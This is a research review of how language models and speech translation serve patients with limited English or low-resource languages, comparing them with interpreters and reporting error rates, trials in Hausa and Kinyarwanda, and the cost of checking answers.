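Hospital documents are usually harder to read than the sixth-grade level (age 11 or 12) recommended for patients. *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language* looked at 50 discharge summaries, which typically required an 11th-grade reading level and averaged 1,520 words. Doctors write these summaries mainly for other doctors, but patients can often see them online. Austad and colleagues examined instructions written for patients and found that even these were often too hard. A formula that counts unfamiliar words put 62% of the instructions for patients who did not prefer English at a ninth-grade level or above, compared with 51% of those for English speakers, though this difference could be due to chance.

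Reading-level formulas were designed for English and mostly rely on the length of sentences and words. They would give misleading results for a Somali or Amharic translation because those languages pack more grammar into each word. A hospital can therefore measure the reading level of its English text but usually not of the translation.

Language models can rewrite a text in simpler words, and some evidence suggests this helps readers. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, published in September 2026, German patients answered 82.2% of questions correctly after reading reports simplified by ChatGPT, compared with 62.2% for the originals. *Challenges of using generative artificial intelligence for diabetes patient education* cites a study in which under 20% of students could understand advice on diabetic foot care written at an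 11th-grade level, but over 60% could when it was rewritten at a sixth-grade level.

Simpler instructions may also improve outcomes. One hospital shortened the sentences in its discharge information for trauma patients and added bullet points and subheadings. Phone calls and readmissions then fell, according to *Improving Patient Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*.

However, most research on simplification does not test what readers learned. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* reviewed 38 studies with 387 lay evaluators, but its main outcomes were ratings and readability scores. Given the Vienna results, patients' ratings of their own understanding deserve little weight.

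Models also often miss the requested reading level. According to *Why We Need Patients and Community at the Center*, a review of 47 studies found that AI tools improved readability but frequently fell short of the target. In *Using AI to Translate and Simplify Spanish Orthopedic Medical Text*, ChatGPT made Spanish text easier to read but did not reach the target grade level either.

A greater danger is that the model drops something the patient needs. Shortening "Take this with food, but not within two hours of milk or antacids" to "take this with food" makes it much easier to read, but the medicine may then not work. A simplified text can also sound too certain. *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* (Naidu, Muthyala and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the only randomized trial of simplified radiology reports that tested patients' comprehension, staff had to edit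 80% of the summaries substantially, mainly to remove speculation and overconfident statements. Patients waited a median of about three to four days for the edited text. In observational studies, fewer than 10% of texts needed review by a professional, perhaps because nobody checked them as closely.

A hospital that wants text both simplified and translated can ask a model to do both at once or in two steps. Lopez and colleagues suggest two steps, using one prompt to clean up a doctor's messy notes and a second to translate them. This is safer when no one at the clinic reads the target language, because the doctor can spend a few minutes comparing the simplified English with the original and restore any missing warning before the translation begins. If the model does both at once, a reviewer who finds a sentence missing in Somali can't tell whether the model removed it to simplify the text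 or omitted it by mistake.

Written translations do not help patients who cannot read. Recordings might, and the London researchers recommend testing audio and video, but they tried neither. A patient can find the evening dose quickly on a page but may have to play a recording several times to find it. A recording also leaves nothing to show a pharmacist, so it is better as an addition to the page than a replacement. Hospitals that use a synthetic voice would need to check its pronunciation as well as the translation.

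### What patients say, and what they do at home

In 2023, Tse and colleagues interviewed 20 Spanish-speaking caregivers of children with chronic conditions. Fourteen of them already used online translation tools to read their child's medical information. One used a second phone to photograph messages on the first so that an app could translate them. Another looked up a result and read that something was seriously wrong with her son's liver, which turned out to be a translation error.

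Half of the 20 caregivers asked their children or other relatives to translate. One said that her son struggled with the names of medicines. If a hospital gives families no translation because software is not accurate enough, many will use the same kind of software at home rather than wait for a professional translation, and no one will check the result. All the caregivers wanted translation built into the portal, and one suggested a simple button.

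Ficerai-Garland and colleagues found similar habits among 20 caregivers who spoke 11 languages. A Spanish speaker photographed medicine instructions to find out how much to give her daughter and how often. A Pashto speaker relied on Google Translate when her daughter had severe tooth pain and no interpreter was available.

They used these tools without fully trusting them. An Uzbek speaker said she checked Google Translate's output two or three times. A Mandarin speaker said she could not tell whether a translation was accurate. She called AI "cold" and humans "warm", but thought some people might prefer a machine for sensitive subjects because no other person would be listening. Caregivers and clinicians worried that hospitals would use AI as a reason to cut human services.

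Both studies were small, and people who agree to an interview about technology may be more comfortable with it than others. For interviews in languages other than English and Spanish, Ficerai-Garland and colleagues analyzed only a telephone interpreter's English version, not the participants' own words.

Privacy was another concern in the interviews. When a parent pastes a clinic note into a public translation app, the company that runs the app receives the text. Lopez and colleagues recommend that hospitals protect their own translations by using a service that stores none of the text or a model that runs on the hospital's own systems. Parents at home rarely have either option. A relative who translates also sees the private information, and a teenager translating her mother's test results learns them before her mother does.

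Lopez and colleagues also want hospitals to tell patients when software has helped with a translation and to stress that a person made the final check. The London researchers recommend a warning in the patient's language if nobody has checked the text. It is less clear what patients want, because neither set of interviews reports their views on being told. Naidu and colleagues conclude that patients generally accept AI-assisted communication when a clinician's oversight is explicit, but that conclusion comes from radiology, not from research on rare languages. A warning also helps little if patients have no one to call about a sentence that looks wrong.

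Very little is known about how patients with limited English use chatbots on their own. *The patient-safety implications of AI-based communication with migrants in general practice*, a review from December 2025, found two papers that proposed chatbots for talking with migrant patients, but neither reported their use. Most caregivers in the 2024 interviews knew of no AI tool other than Google Translate. More caregivers probably know of others now that chatbots are much more common.

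Unlike a translated page, a chatbot could explain what "signs of infection" means, answer a follow-up question at midnight and, if it can speak, help someone who cannot read. But it may also answer from general knowledge instead of the doctor's plan. If a doctor has told a patient to stop a kidney medicine for a week, and the patient asks about the medicine without mentioning this, the chatbot may well advise taking it every day.

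## Can speech translation replace a medical interpreter?

Patients mostly ask questions and agree to treatment aloud, so translating the paperwork solves only part of the problem. Speech translation can also help people who cannot read a translated page, and many low-resource languages, such as Wolof, are mainly spoken. It could help these patients most, but so far it works best in languages such as Spanish, for which interpreters are easiest to find.

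### From one voice to another

Most speech translation systems run three programs in sequence. Speech recognition turns the doctor's words into text, a translation program translates the text, and speech synthesis reads the result aloud. Some systems add steps. *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes an app built at UTHealth Houston, a Texas university, that uses the earlier conversation and a list of medical terms to refine the transcript before translating it.

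Later programs in the chain usually pass on an early mistake. If the first program transcribes "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty milligrams", the other two can work perfectly and the patient still gets the wrong dose, in a clear and confident voice. If the three steps fail independently, the chance that a sentence comes through correctly is the product of their success rates:

P(sentence correct) = P(recognition) × P(translation) × P(synthesis)

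The rates in this table are invented to show the effect.

| | Well-supported language | Low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition correct | 95% | 80% |
| Translation correct | 95% | 80% |
| Synthesis correct | 98% | 90% |
| Whole sentence correct | 88% | 58% |
| Question and answer both correct | 78% | 33% |

No single step in the last column looks hopeless, but together the steps would produce an error in two of every three exchanges. In practice the steps are not independent, because a translation program can sometimes correct a wrong word from its context. Many errors are also harmless.

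The alternative is a single model that translates speech directly into speech, which avoids passing a faulty transcript from one program to the next. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (Koudounas, Futami and colleagues, 2026) compared both designs on 40 short clips of medical conversation between English and Chinese. Native speakers preferred a three-program chain 70% of the time and the best single model 17%. The researchers attribute the chain's advantage to its dedicated translation program. However, people judged only four systems, so a better single model could reverse the result.

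Koudounas and colleagues ran automatic tests on ten widely supported languages. The three-program chain did much worse when translating from English into Hindi and Korean, for which developers have less recorded speech to train synthetic voices. The researchers conclude that a chain's weakest part in each language limits its performance.

For smaller languages, one of the required models may not exist. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) describes several freely available models adapted to Bemba, a major language of Zambia, but only one of the translation models directly supports translation from Bemba into English. A consultation needs both directions, because the doctor also has to understand the patient. A single speech-to-speech model doesn't avoid this shortage, because developers usually train such models on recordings paired with translations,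 which are even scarcer than paired text.

### Accents, noise and delay

Speech recognition works less well for some accents than others. In *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026), 174 English speakers read out short requests, about half of them on health, and four systems translated the requests into Portuguese. Portuguese speakers answered questions about each translation, and bilingual checkers marked the answers. The English speakers then saw the results and rated whether they would trust and use the translation. It was rated usable by 66% of White American speakers, 49% of Black American speakers and 43% of Hindi speakers.

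Part of that gap reflects different attitudes, because White Americans also gave higher ratings before they saw any results. But the checkers also scored translations of Hindi speakers about 14 points lower on a 100-point scale than translations of White Americans. All the speakers read prepared text in quiet surroundings, so Attanasio and colleagues think the results may be better than a clinic would get.

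*What do the metrics mean?* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate machine interpreting, describes a study of medical consultations in which translation apps worked best when people spoke fluently, plainly and in full sentences. Patients who are in pain or frightened rarely speak that way. The apps also did much better in European languages than in others. Dialects are probably a bigger problem in speech than in writing, because someone who writes standard Arabic still describes a stomach ache in Moroccan or Iraqi Arabic when speaking.

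Patients also mix languages. Like many such programs, LingualAI has users select one language for the patient and one for the clinician. If a Filipino patient says "biopsy" in the middle of a Tagalog sentence, a program set to Tagalog may transcribe it as a similar-sounding Tagalog word. Speech recognition programs can also write phrases that nobody said, particularly during pauses, because they work partly by predicting the next words. The patient would then hear an invented sentence as if the doctor had said it. No clinical test of AI interpreting seems to have counted how often either problem occurs or measured the effect of background noise.

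LingualAI's delay averaged 9.7 seconds per message. People normally reply to each other within about a second, though Singh and colleagues consider the delay short enough for a smooth conversation. At that average, the 33 lines of dialogue in their three test scenes would involve more than five minutes of waiting. An interpreter who lets the speaker finish also lengthens a visit, but can then start talking almost at once.

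### What interpreters do besides translate

An opinion article in InSight+ (2026), an Australian medical publication, argues that interpreters have to convey meaning between people with different cultures and medical knowledge, as well as convert words from one language to another. It says many clinicians treat them as a "vocal box" that only converts the words. In the research it describes, most interpreters wanted a short briefing before the patient arrived, but fewer than half of the clinicians agreed.

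Under the standards of practice of the US National Council on Interpreting in Health Care, interpreters should correct their own mistakes, manage the pace of the conversation and alert both sides to cultural misunderstandings. The table gives examples and a judgment of what current software could do.

| Task | Example | Could software do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for clarification | A doctor says "hold the medicine", which could mean stop it or keep it | Yes, if its developers have it ask before translating |
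| Notice confusion | A patient says yes but looks lost | Partly. It could flag an answer that doesn't fit the question, but a system with only a microphone misses the face |
| Explain cultural meaning | A patient fasting for Ramadan is told to take a tablet with lunch | Partly. A language model knows about fasting but may wrongly assume that this patient fasts |
| Correct an earlier mistake | "Fifty" should have been "fifteen" | Partly. Later sentences may reveal the error, but most apps translate and move on |
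| Recognize the wrong language | Staff chose Farsi for a Dari speaker | Partly. Automatic language detection is less reliable for small languages |

Researchers have hardly tested these possibilities with patients. LingualAI's developers designed it to bring in a human interpreter when its confidence is low or the subject is serious, but their study did not test this feature. The feature would also fail to help when the software mistranslates with high confidence.

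### Error rates in clinical speech

*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful independent test. Researchers at Georgia State University took 14 passages, averaging 78.5 words, from recordings of real appointments and kept the doctors' "ah"s and rambling sentences. In early 2026, one of the researchers read each passage into Google Translate's voice mode for translation into six languages. Trained interpreters worked from the original recordings. Professional translators then translated all the results back into English, and a clinician judged which errors mattered without knowing whether they came from a person or the app.

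| Language | Google Translate, passages with a clinically significant error | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Vietnamese | 2 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Amharic | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Arabic | 5 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Swahili | 7 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Burmese | 8 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| All six | 28 of 84 (33%) | 4 of 84 (5%) |

The app's error rate was 14% in Spanish and Vietnamese and 43% in the other four languages. In one significant error, "every morning even if you don't have a headache" became "if you don't have a headache every morning", which could easily lead a patient to skip a medicine.

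The ranking of the languages is uncertain because each was tested on only 14 passages. The Amharic interpreter made three of the four human errors, so a hospital can't assume that any trained interpreter will be much better than the app. None of the interpreters had national certification. Another weakness is that one researcher screened the app's output and a different one screened the interpreters'. However, the two had agreed closely on a shared sample, and a difference in strictness is unlikely to explain a gap of 33% to 5%.

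Other parts of the study design probably favored the app. The speaker read clearly while holding the phone, rather than talking from across the room as a doctor might. The interpreters worked from a recording, so they could not ask for clarification. Feinberg and colleagues also tested only translation from English into other languages, so the results don't show how well the app would translate a patient's description of chest pain into English.

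In *The feasibility of using artificial intelligence-powered translation software*, Chow, Maurya and colleagues tested software in live appointments in Sydney. They recruited ten Arabic-speaking women with low-risk pregnancies in June and July 2025. Each woman had one appointment with an interpreter and one with the software while an interpreter watched. Half of the women were satisfied or very satisfied with the software, and six had no difficulty understanding it. But the interpreters rated it 3.2 out of 10 for meaning and found factual errors in 60% of cases. Network failures caused further delays.

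The researchers point out that interpreters have an interest in software doing badly, and only one interpreter scored each case. The researchers had the opposite interest, because they had helped design the software. The women's satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy, since patients can misjudge how much they have understood, as in the Vienna anesthesia study.

Clinicians may be a little harder to reassure. Feinberg and colleagues cite research on live voice translation in which health professionals said they achieved their goal in over 80% of consultations but were satisfied with the communication in only 54%.

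The best results come from Singh and colleagues, who developed their university's app and tested it on three scripted ear, nose and throat appointments in English and Spanish. Nine bilingual clinicians rated the recordings on a five-point scale without being told which were by certified interpreters. To pass, the app had to score within 0.3 points of the interpreters. It passed on terminology, meaning and completeness, but not on clarity (4.36 vs. 4.88) or fluency (3.72 vs. 4.86). With a stricter margin of 0.2, it passed only on terminology.

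The raters often disagreed with each other, and a few dangerous errors might not show up in the averages. The scripts contained none of the interruptions and half-finished sentences of a real visit. The study is good evidence that the app can convey routine Spanish, but not that it would work in a busy clinic or with Somali.

The developers estimate that the app costs 3 to 4 cents to run for a ten-minute conversation, compared with $6.90 to $10.60 for an interpreter by phone or video. The app's figure covers only computing, not the clinician's extra waiting time or any human interpreter who has to take over.

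*Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, published in June 2026, also reports promising results from outpatient consultations but advises against replacing interpreters. Unlike low-resource languages, Chinese and Japanese both have plenty of text to train on.

### Hospital trials in 2026

Monash Health, a large public health service in Melbourne, is working with the Australian company Heidi to test an interpreting tool in its hospitals and clinics. The tool will start with ten common languages, according to Monash Health's *Partnering to develop and rollout world-leading AI language translation tool in hospitals*, which does not name them. Human interpreters will remain, especially for complex care and sensitive conversations.

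*Co-designing an AI-supported interpreting & translation application* (Jedwab, Plecic and Yap, 2026) describes what is probably an earlier stage of the same project. The Monash team, which drew on the interpreters' own department, planned to assess accuracy and usability in outpatient appointments. No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

People in the area speak more than 130 languages, and the service's 70 staff interpreters cover 29 languages and dialects, according to Monash Health's *Interpreter services*. Ten languages may well cover most patients who need help, but they leave out at least 120 others, including many that the staff interpreters don't speak either.

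Heidi says its products support 2.7 million patient interactions a week in 110 languages (Lagonsin, 2026, *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*). That figure covers all its products and does not measure how accurately any of them interprets.

St James's Hospital in Dublin hired interpreters 9,382 times in 2025, about 26 times a day. In July 2026 it was asking technology companies to quote for an alternative, according to the Carlow Nationalist's *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times* (2026). In *Lost in translation*, an Irish Times column dated December 3, Emerson (2026) presented AI translation in an emergency department as a good news story and suggested that if it can work there, it can succeed in most places.

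An emergency department is a hard test for speech translation because it is noisy and rushed. But an imperfect tool may be acceptable there, because waiting for an interpreter can be dangerous. A tool that succeeds there might still not be good enough for a planned operation, or for a language it was not tested in. No Irish hospital seems to have published error rates.

Companies are selling similar tools elsewhere. In the UK, Word360 has launched an AI interpreter called Wondaa for everyday clinical conversations, according to Healthcare Today's *Fixing language barriers in the NHS* (2026). In the United States, the interpreting company Equiti bought Lexi AI in October. *Equiti Acquires Lexi AI to Pair Autonomous Language Models* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Lexi covers more than 35 languages and dialects, while Equiti's human interpreters cover more than 250, including American Sign Language.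 Staff can start a routine check with the AI and switch to a person if something serious comes up. These details come from the companies' descriptions rather than from test results.

The AI does not help patients who speak one of the roughly 200 languages that only Equiti's interpreters cover. Languages whose interpreters are hard to find, such as Quechua, are more likely to be in that group than Spanish or Mandarin.

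### An interpreter, a relative or nobody

Interpreters' organizations mostly object to replacing interpreters with AI, not to every use of it. The Interpreting SAFE AI Task Force, a US coalition that includes interpreters and language companies, wants people to be able to choose a human interpreter and wants someone to be accountable when the AI makes a mistake.

Clinicians who favor AI interpreting argue that the usual comparison with a medical interpreter is unfair, because at two in the morning the alternative to an app may be the patient's teenage son or no help at all. Singh and colleagues see a role for AI interpreting in urgent, after-hours and poorly funded care, where proceeding without translation could also harm the patient. Kokorelias and colleagues report that even imperfect AI interpreting often reassures patients.

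The argument for speech translation is strongest for a short, urgent question in a common language. Matching a relative's interpreting is a low standard, as the Vienna study showed. But a relative has advantages over an app. A daughter, for example, speaks her mother's dialect, knows which medicines she takes and can see when she is confused.

Patients also go without an interpreter partly because of what hospitals pay for. The InSight+ article reports that clinicians with access to free interpreters were far more likely to use them. The Prince Charles Hospital in Brisbane has trialled human interpreters by video or phone at any hour in its emergency department. Staff expected almost immediate access because a similar trial in another state had an average wait of 36 seconds, according to Metro North Health's *On-demand video interpreter service reducing barriers to healthcare*. LingualAI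 takes longer than that to translate four messages. However, the average covers all languages, and the wait for a rare one could be much longer.

For a rare language, the phone service may have no interpreter free and the app may not support it. If the app does, the Burmese and Swahili results suggest that about half of a doctor's longer explanations could contain a significant error. No published study seems to have directly compared using an app with relying on a relative, so it is unknown which is better. Researchers could find out by repeating the Vienna study with a third group of patients who use an app, and asking all three groups the same factual questions afterward.

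## What differs where most patients speak a low-resource language?

In northern Nigeria, a nurse and a mother usually both speak Hausa, so they don't need an interpreter. The language barrier is between them and the medical guidelines, textbooks and software, which are mostly in English. *AFRIDOC-MT* (Alabi, Azime and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hausa alone has 78.5 million speakers.

Where most patients speak a low-resource language, people often want medical advice from the software, rather than just translation. A hospital in Seattle might need a doctor's instructions translated into Somali. But a community health worker, who has narrow training and may be a village's only source of care, often has no such instructions and wants to know what to do about a child's fever. Many projects in Africa and South Asia therefore use language models to answer questions, with translation as at most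 one step.

It also changes who can catch mistakes. Unlike the doctor in Seattle, a Hausa-speaking health worker can read the software's output and would notice a made-up word, but may not notice that a fluent answer recommends the wrong drug.

### Answering directly or going through English

Suppose a mother asks in Hausa about a feverish child who can no longer drink, which is a sign of an emergency. Two designs could answer her, and they fail at different steps. A model can work directly in Hausa, or software can translate her question into English, have a model answer in English, and translate the answer back.

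| Step | Direct answer | Through English |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the question | The model misreads the Hausa | The translation drops or changes a symptom |
| Finding the answer | The model fails to use what it learned from English medical text | The model misses local context that the translation lost |
| Writing the answer | Broken Hausa, or another language entirely | A correct English answer becomes a wrong Hausa one |

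The last step, translating the English answer into the patient's language, is probably the weakest part of the English route. Alabi and colleagues tested 12 systems, and all of them translated much worse into five African languages, including Hausa, than out of them. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) also describes translation into African languages as harder for models than tasks that mainly require understanding. If the translator confuses "antibiotic" with "insecticide", as Google Translate did in Tigrinya, the patient gets a wrong answer even if the English one was right. A health worker who reads English can skip this step and explain the answer to the patient, but many patients using a chatbot alone cannot.

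A third design uses prepared messages instead of free translation. Mwana, a breastfeeding service described in *Usability and Usefulness of SMS-Based Artificial Intelligence Intervention (Mwana) on Breastfeeding Outcomes*, matches a message such as "I have nipple pain" to a prepared topic. Local translators put the service's messages into Hausa and Swahili. People can check each text once, before any mother sees it. The service can still match a message to the wrong topic, and it can't answer questions that nobody anticipated.

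### Which route does better?

The most direct comparison is *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025), which used 3,153 WhatsApp messages that pregnant women, mothers and caregivers had sent to an Indian charity in English, Nepali or one of five Indian languages. Models had to label each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell. Many people in India type their language in Latin letters, and 702 of the 860 Hindi messages in the sample were written this way, so the researchers also tested whether the script affected the models' performance. The scores below are weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards both finding the messages that belong under a label and not applying it to others. GPT-4o did all the script conversions.

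| Message typed in | Text the model received | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local script | Original | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Local script | English translation | 77.9 | 75.1 |
| Latin letters | Original | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Latin letters | English translation | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| Latin letters | Same language in local script | 80.1 | 78.0 |

Translating the message into English first helped when the model struggled with the original text and made results slightly worse when it did not. Rewriting the message in the language's own script worked best, perhaps because this changes the spelling but not the wording. The four best models recognized only 65% to 68% of emergencies, whether the message was in English, local script or Latin letters, so language was not the main obstacle to recognizing them.

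The experiment did not test translating answers back from English, because the models only had to produce a label. Other evidence on whether to work through English is more limited. In *Efficient Multilingual Dialogue Processing via Translation Pipelines and Distilled Language Models* (2026), a system that worked through English answered health questions well in Hindi, Marathi and Tamil, where its translation model was strong, and less well in Telugu. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Generating Telugu Responses* (2026) found that Perplexity gave better answers about maternal health when prompted in Telugu.

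Translating a question into English can also remove context. In *CulturALL* (2026), a non-medical test of questions rooted in local culture, models' accuracy fell from about 44% to 36% when they received English translations instead of the original questions. Models could lose accuracy in the same way on questions about a local remedy or a fasting custom.

No published study seems to have compared the two ways of producing a finished clinical answer to a patient's question in an African language: answering directly in that language, or translating the question into English and the answer back. The results so far favor direct answering with a strong model. Translating through English makes more sense for a model that knows medicine in English but writes poor Hausa, provided a separate, better translator is available.

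### Twelve questions in Hausa

In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (July 2026) tested five small models that can run on ordinary computers without an internet connection. They also tested a frontier model, one of the most capable systems from the large AI companies, through Google's Gemini service. The small models had 4 to 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and two had extra medical training.

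The researchers wrote four questions each about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, in English and Hausa. For each disease, one question was about the standard treatment, one described an emergency, one was about whether a traditional remedy was enough, and one was meant to elicit a dangerous answer. In the last tuberculosis question, a patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop treatment. The correct answer is no, because treatment takes six months and stopping early promotes drug resistance.

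Two fluent Hausa speakers scored all 128 responses against Nigerian national guidelines, without seeing each other's scores. A correct answer scored 2 and a partial one 1. Wrong, missing or unintelligible answers scored 0, and harmful ones −1. The local models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. The frontier model averaged 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa, and gave no harmful answers in either language.

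Some calls to the frontier model failed, and the five local models account for 120 of the 128 responses, so the frontier result is based on only eight. The published averages for each disease are consistent only if all eight were about tuberculosis, so a fairer comparison uses only the tuberculosis questions. The second row below is calculated from the published averages.

| Models and questions | English | Hausa |
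|---|---|---|
| Five local models, all questions | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| Five local models, tuberculosis only | 1.60 | 0.05 |
| Frontier model, tuberculosis only | 2.00 | 1.75 |

The gap is still just as wide. Four questions are enough to show that a model can give good clinical answers in Hausa, but not that it does so reliably or that its answers about malaria are good.

The local models averaged −0.03 in Hausa, so Gabriel and colleagues overstate the result when they describe them as harmful on average. The second rater gave them an average of +0.18. An average near zero can also result from models not answering, and several mostly failed to answer. MedGemma 4B timed out on most of the Hausa questions, Gemma 2 often refused, and Llama 3.1 answered a substantial minority in Swahili, which is unrelated to Hausa. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 more often gave harmful content, which is worse for a patient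 than no answer.

The share of harmful answers is uncertain too. In the first count, 38% of the local models' Hausa answers were rated harmful, compared with 5% in English, but the two raters disagreed about whether a garbled reply to an emergency counts as harm. The Hausa figure fell to 25% after the researchers settled on a rule. Neither rater had clinical training, and one question used a Yoruba word for a herbal remedy that seemed to confuse the models.

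These scores measure whole answers, so they are not comparable with the error rates for translated discharge sheets. A model can fail because it misinterpreted the Hausa, could not apply its knowledge to the question, or could not write the reply. The study did not test the English route, which would help separate these causes. Since the local models did well in English, adding an offline translator might make some of them usable in Hausa. Meta's NLLB covers Hausa and has versions with 1.3 and 3.3 billion parameters, both smaller than any of the five models.

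### Are small models the problem?

In larger tests, cheaper models' scores also drop much more outside English. In *HealMed*, the nine-language medical test, the five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 79% to 84% in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. These scores were 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points below their results in languages with more text. No downloadable model scored above 60% in the three languages. When ten of the models wrote free answers, half of the Swahili answers and 64% of the Zulu answers had problems with medical terms.

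Size explains only part of this, because some of the downloadable models were very large. Training data also matters. In the Hausa study, the medically trained models did no better than general ones, and Gabriel and colleagues suspect this is because the medical training was in English. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* supports that explanation. After small models were trained on medical questions in 12 languages, including Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, scores rose from 42.0% to 57.3% for MedGemma 4B and from 43.8% to 62.2% for Qwen3 4B. The gains were particularly large in the African languages.

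The best frontier model in that comparison scored 77.3%, so training narrowed the gap but did not close it. The test also did not require the models to write their own answers. A middle option is a model such as gpt-oss-20B, which scored 67.4% across the 12 languages and can run on a well-equipped laptop.

Four of the five local models in the Hausa study date from 2024, and newer small models may do better. A clinic should still not infer from a model's English score that the model is safe in Hausa. Twelve questions and two fluent readers were enough to reveal the failure in this study, so a small organization can run a basic check.

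### Health texts and tests in African and Indian languages

Building better models and checking them both require text that people have carefully translated or written. Alabi and colleagues had 334 WHO health articles, about 10,000 sentences, translated into five African languages. They paid four translators per language $1,250 each for 2,500 sentences, or $5,000 per language before coordination and checking, which is a small sum for a health ministry. The articles cover general health topics and are not patient instructions.

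In experiments with this collection, most general models did worse when they translated ten sentences at a time than when they translated one at a time. They left out text, repeated phrases or switched to another language. In more recent tests, Gemini did better with whole documents, so the best amount of text to translate at once seems to depend on the model.

Many medical benchmarks start from English questions. For *AfrIFact* (2026), researchers wrote health claims in English and used the *AFRIDOC-MT* translations to provide evidence in other languages. Starting from English saves labor, but it cannot show how a model handles the way a Hausa or Telugu speaker would describe an illness. Translation also affects the scores. When bilingual experts corrected the *HealMed* questions, models' accuracy moved by an average of 3.8 percentage points in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, sometimes up and sometimes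 down.

In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Lalani and colleagues (2025) asked community members and local organizations in India what a health chatbot should be able to answer and how to score it. Such work is still unusual. *InclusionMed* (2026) counted 388 medical tests released since May 2023, and 88% of them included English. Even a chatbot for local users may be tested in English. Myna Bolo, an Indian assistant for sexual and reproductive health, works in Hindi, Marathi, English and a mix of Hindi and English, but *Beyond the Rubric* (2025) evaluated only its English answers.

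### Health workers in Rwanda

The best evidence from health workers' own questions comes from Rwanda. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026), 101 community health workers recorded questions in Kinyarwanda about typical cases, and 5,609 passed a quality check. General practitioners, nurses and five models answered them, and clinical experts rated a sample of the answers on 11 criteria.

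In English, the best model, Gemini 2, averaged 4.56 out of 5. All five models beat the local clinicians, partly because the clinicians wrote short answers that left out important information. On 105 other questions, asked and answered in Kinyarwanda, four models scored an average of only 0.15 points lower and still beat the clinicians. The fifth, the medically trained Meditron, produced nothing usable. This fits the Hausa result, since the models that still did well in Kinyarwanda were large general ones.

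The test conditions were better than those in a village clinic. The health workers had a day of training in how to describe a case and recorded in quiet places. Nurses rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 recordings, and linguists corrected the transcripts before any model processed them, whereas in daily use nobody would correct a misheard symptom. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to use recordings of actual consultations between health workers and patients, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

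### Services that patients already use

Jacaranda Health's PROMPTS service had reached 4.4 million mothers in four African countries by November 20, 2026, according to *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers* (Williams, 2026). In Kenya, it sends text messages about pregnancy in English or Swahili and answers questions. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, a randomized trial, reports that software sorts incoming messages and replies to about 86% of them. Trained staff handle the rest around the clock and answer urgent ones within a minute.

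Jacaranda tracks the service with measures such as how many messages arrive and how many questions get resolved. These measures can reveal a breakdown quickly, but a Swahili message with the wrong advice could still arrive on time and count as resolved.

In Ethiopia, Biru, Gemechu and colleagues (*AFP assistant*, 2026) built a polio chatbot in Amharic, Afaan Oromo and English that looks up passages in a checked collection before it answers. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash after it performed best in the two Ethiopian languages, while Llama 3.1 did poorly, but they asked only five questions per language. Their reported accuracy of 90% is how often the model predicted the next token correctly during training, not how often its answers were right.

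Each service covers only some of a country's languages. A COVID-19 chatbot in Malawi offered Chichewa and English but no other local language, according to *Prospective Acceptability and Usability of a WhatsApp Chatbot for Epidemic Response*. A developer quoted in *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2025) said that models support many of the major Indian languages but lack many African ones. India's government also runs a language platform, BHASHINI, which one hospital uses to dictate notes and discharge instructions, according to an official statement reported in IANS's *BHASHINI showcases multilingual AI healthcare solutions* (2026). The statement gives no error rates.

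Published deployments remain rare. *Multilinguality at the Edge* (2026), a survey of work on small multilingual models, found that only 36 of 232 papers involved actual use. One of the 36 described ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in Rajasthan.

### Checking costs far more than answering

Kinyarwanda splits into more tokens than English, so answers averaged 1,173 tokens and cost $0.0044 each, compared with 905 tokens and $0.0035 in English. Rutunda and colleagues considered a scenario in which each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asks one question every working day, or about 15 million questions a year. The rough costs would be as follows.

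| Task | Cost per answer | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers in English | $0.0035 | $53,000 |
| Model answers in Kinyarwanda | $0.0044 | $66,000 |
| AI judge rates every Kinyarwanda answer | $0.122 | $1.8 million |
| Expert rates every answer, at a tenth of the study's pay | $0.92 | $13.8 million |

The extra tokens would cost the country about $13,500 a year, while human checking would cost about 200 times as much as the answers. Checking a random 1% of answers at the experts' full rate of $9.17 would cost about $1.4 million. Checking a sample can show that a model often gets malaria doses wrong, but most of the wrong answers will still reach patients.

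AI judges are not yet a good substitute for clinicians in rating answers. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) had five models and six clinicians rate answers to the Rwandan questions. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on four of 11 criteria, and combining several judges raised that to five. Four of the five judges' ratings tended to differ more from the clinicians' in Kinyarwanda. The clinicians also disagreed with each other fairly often, so their ratings are imperfect as well as expensive.

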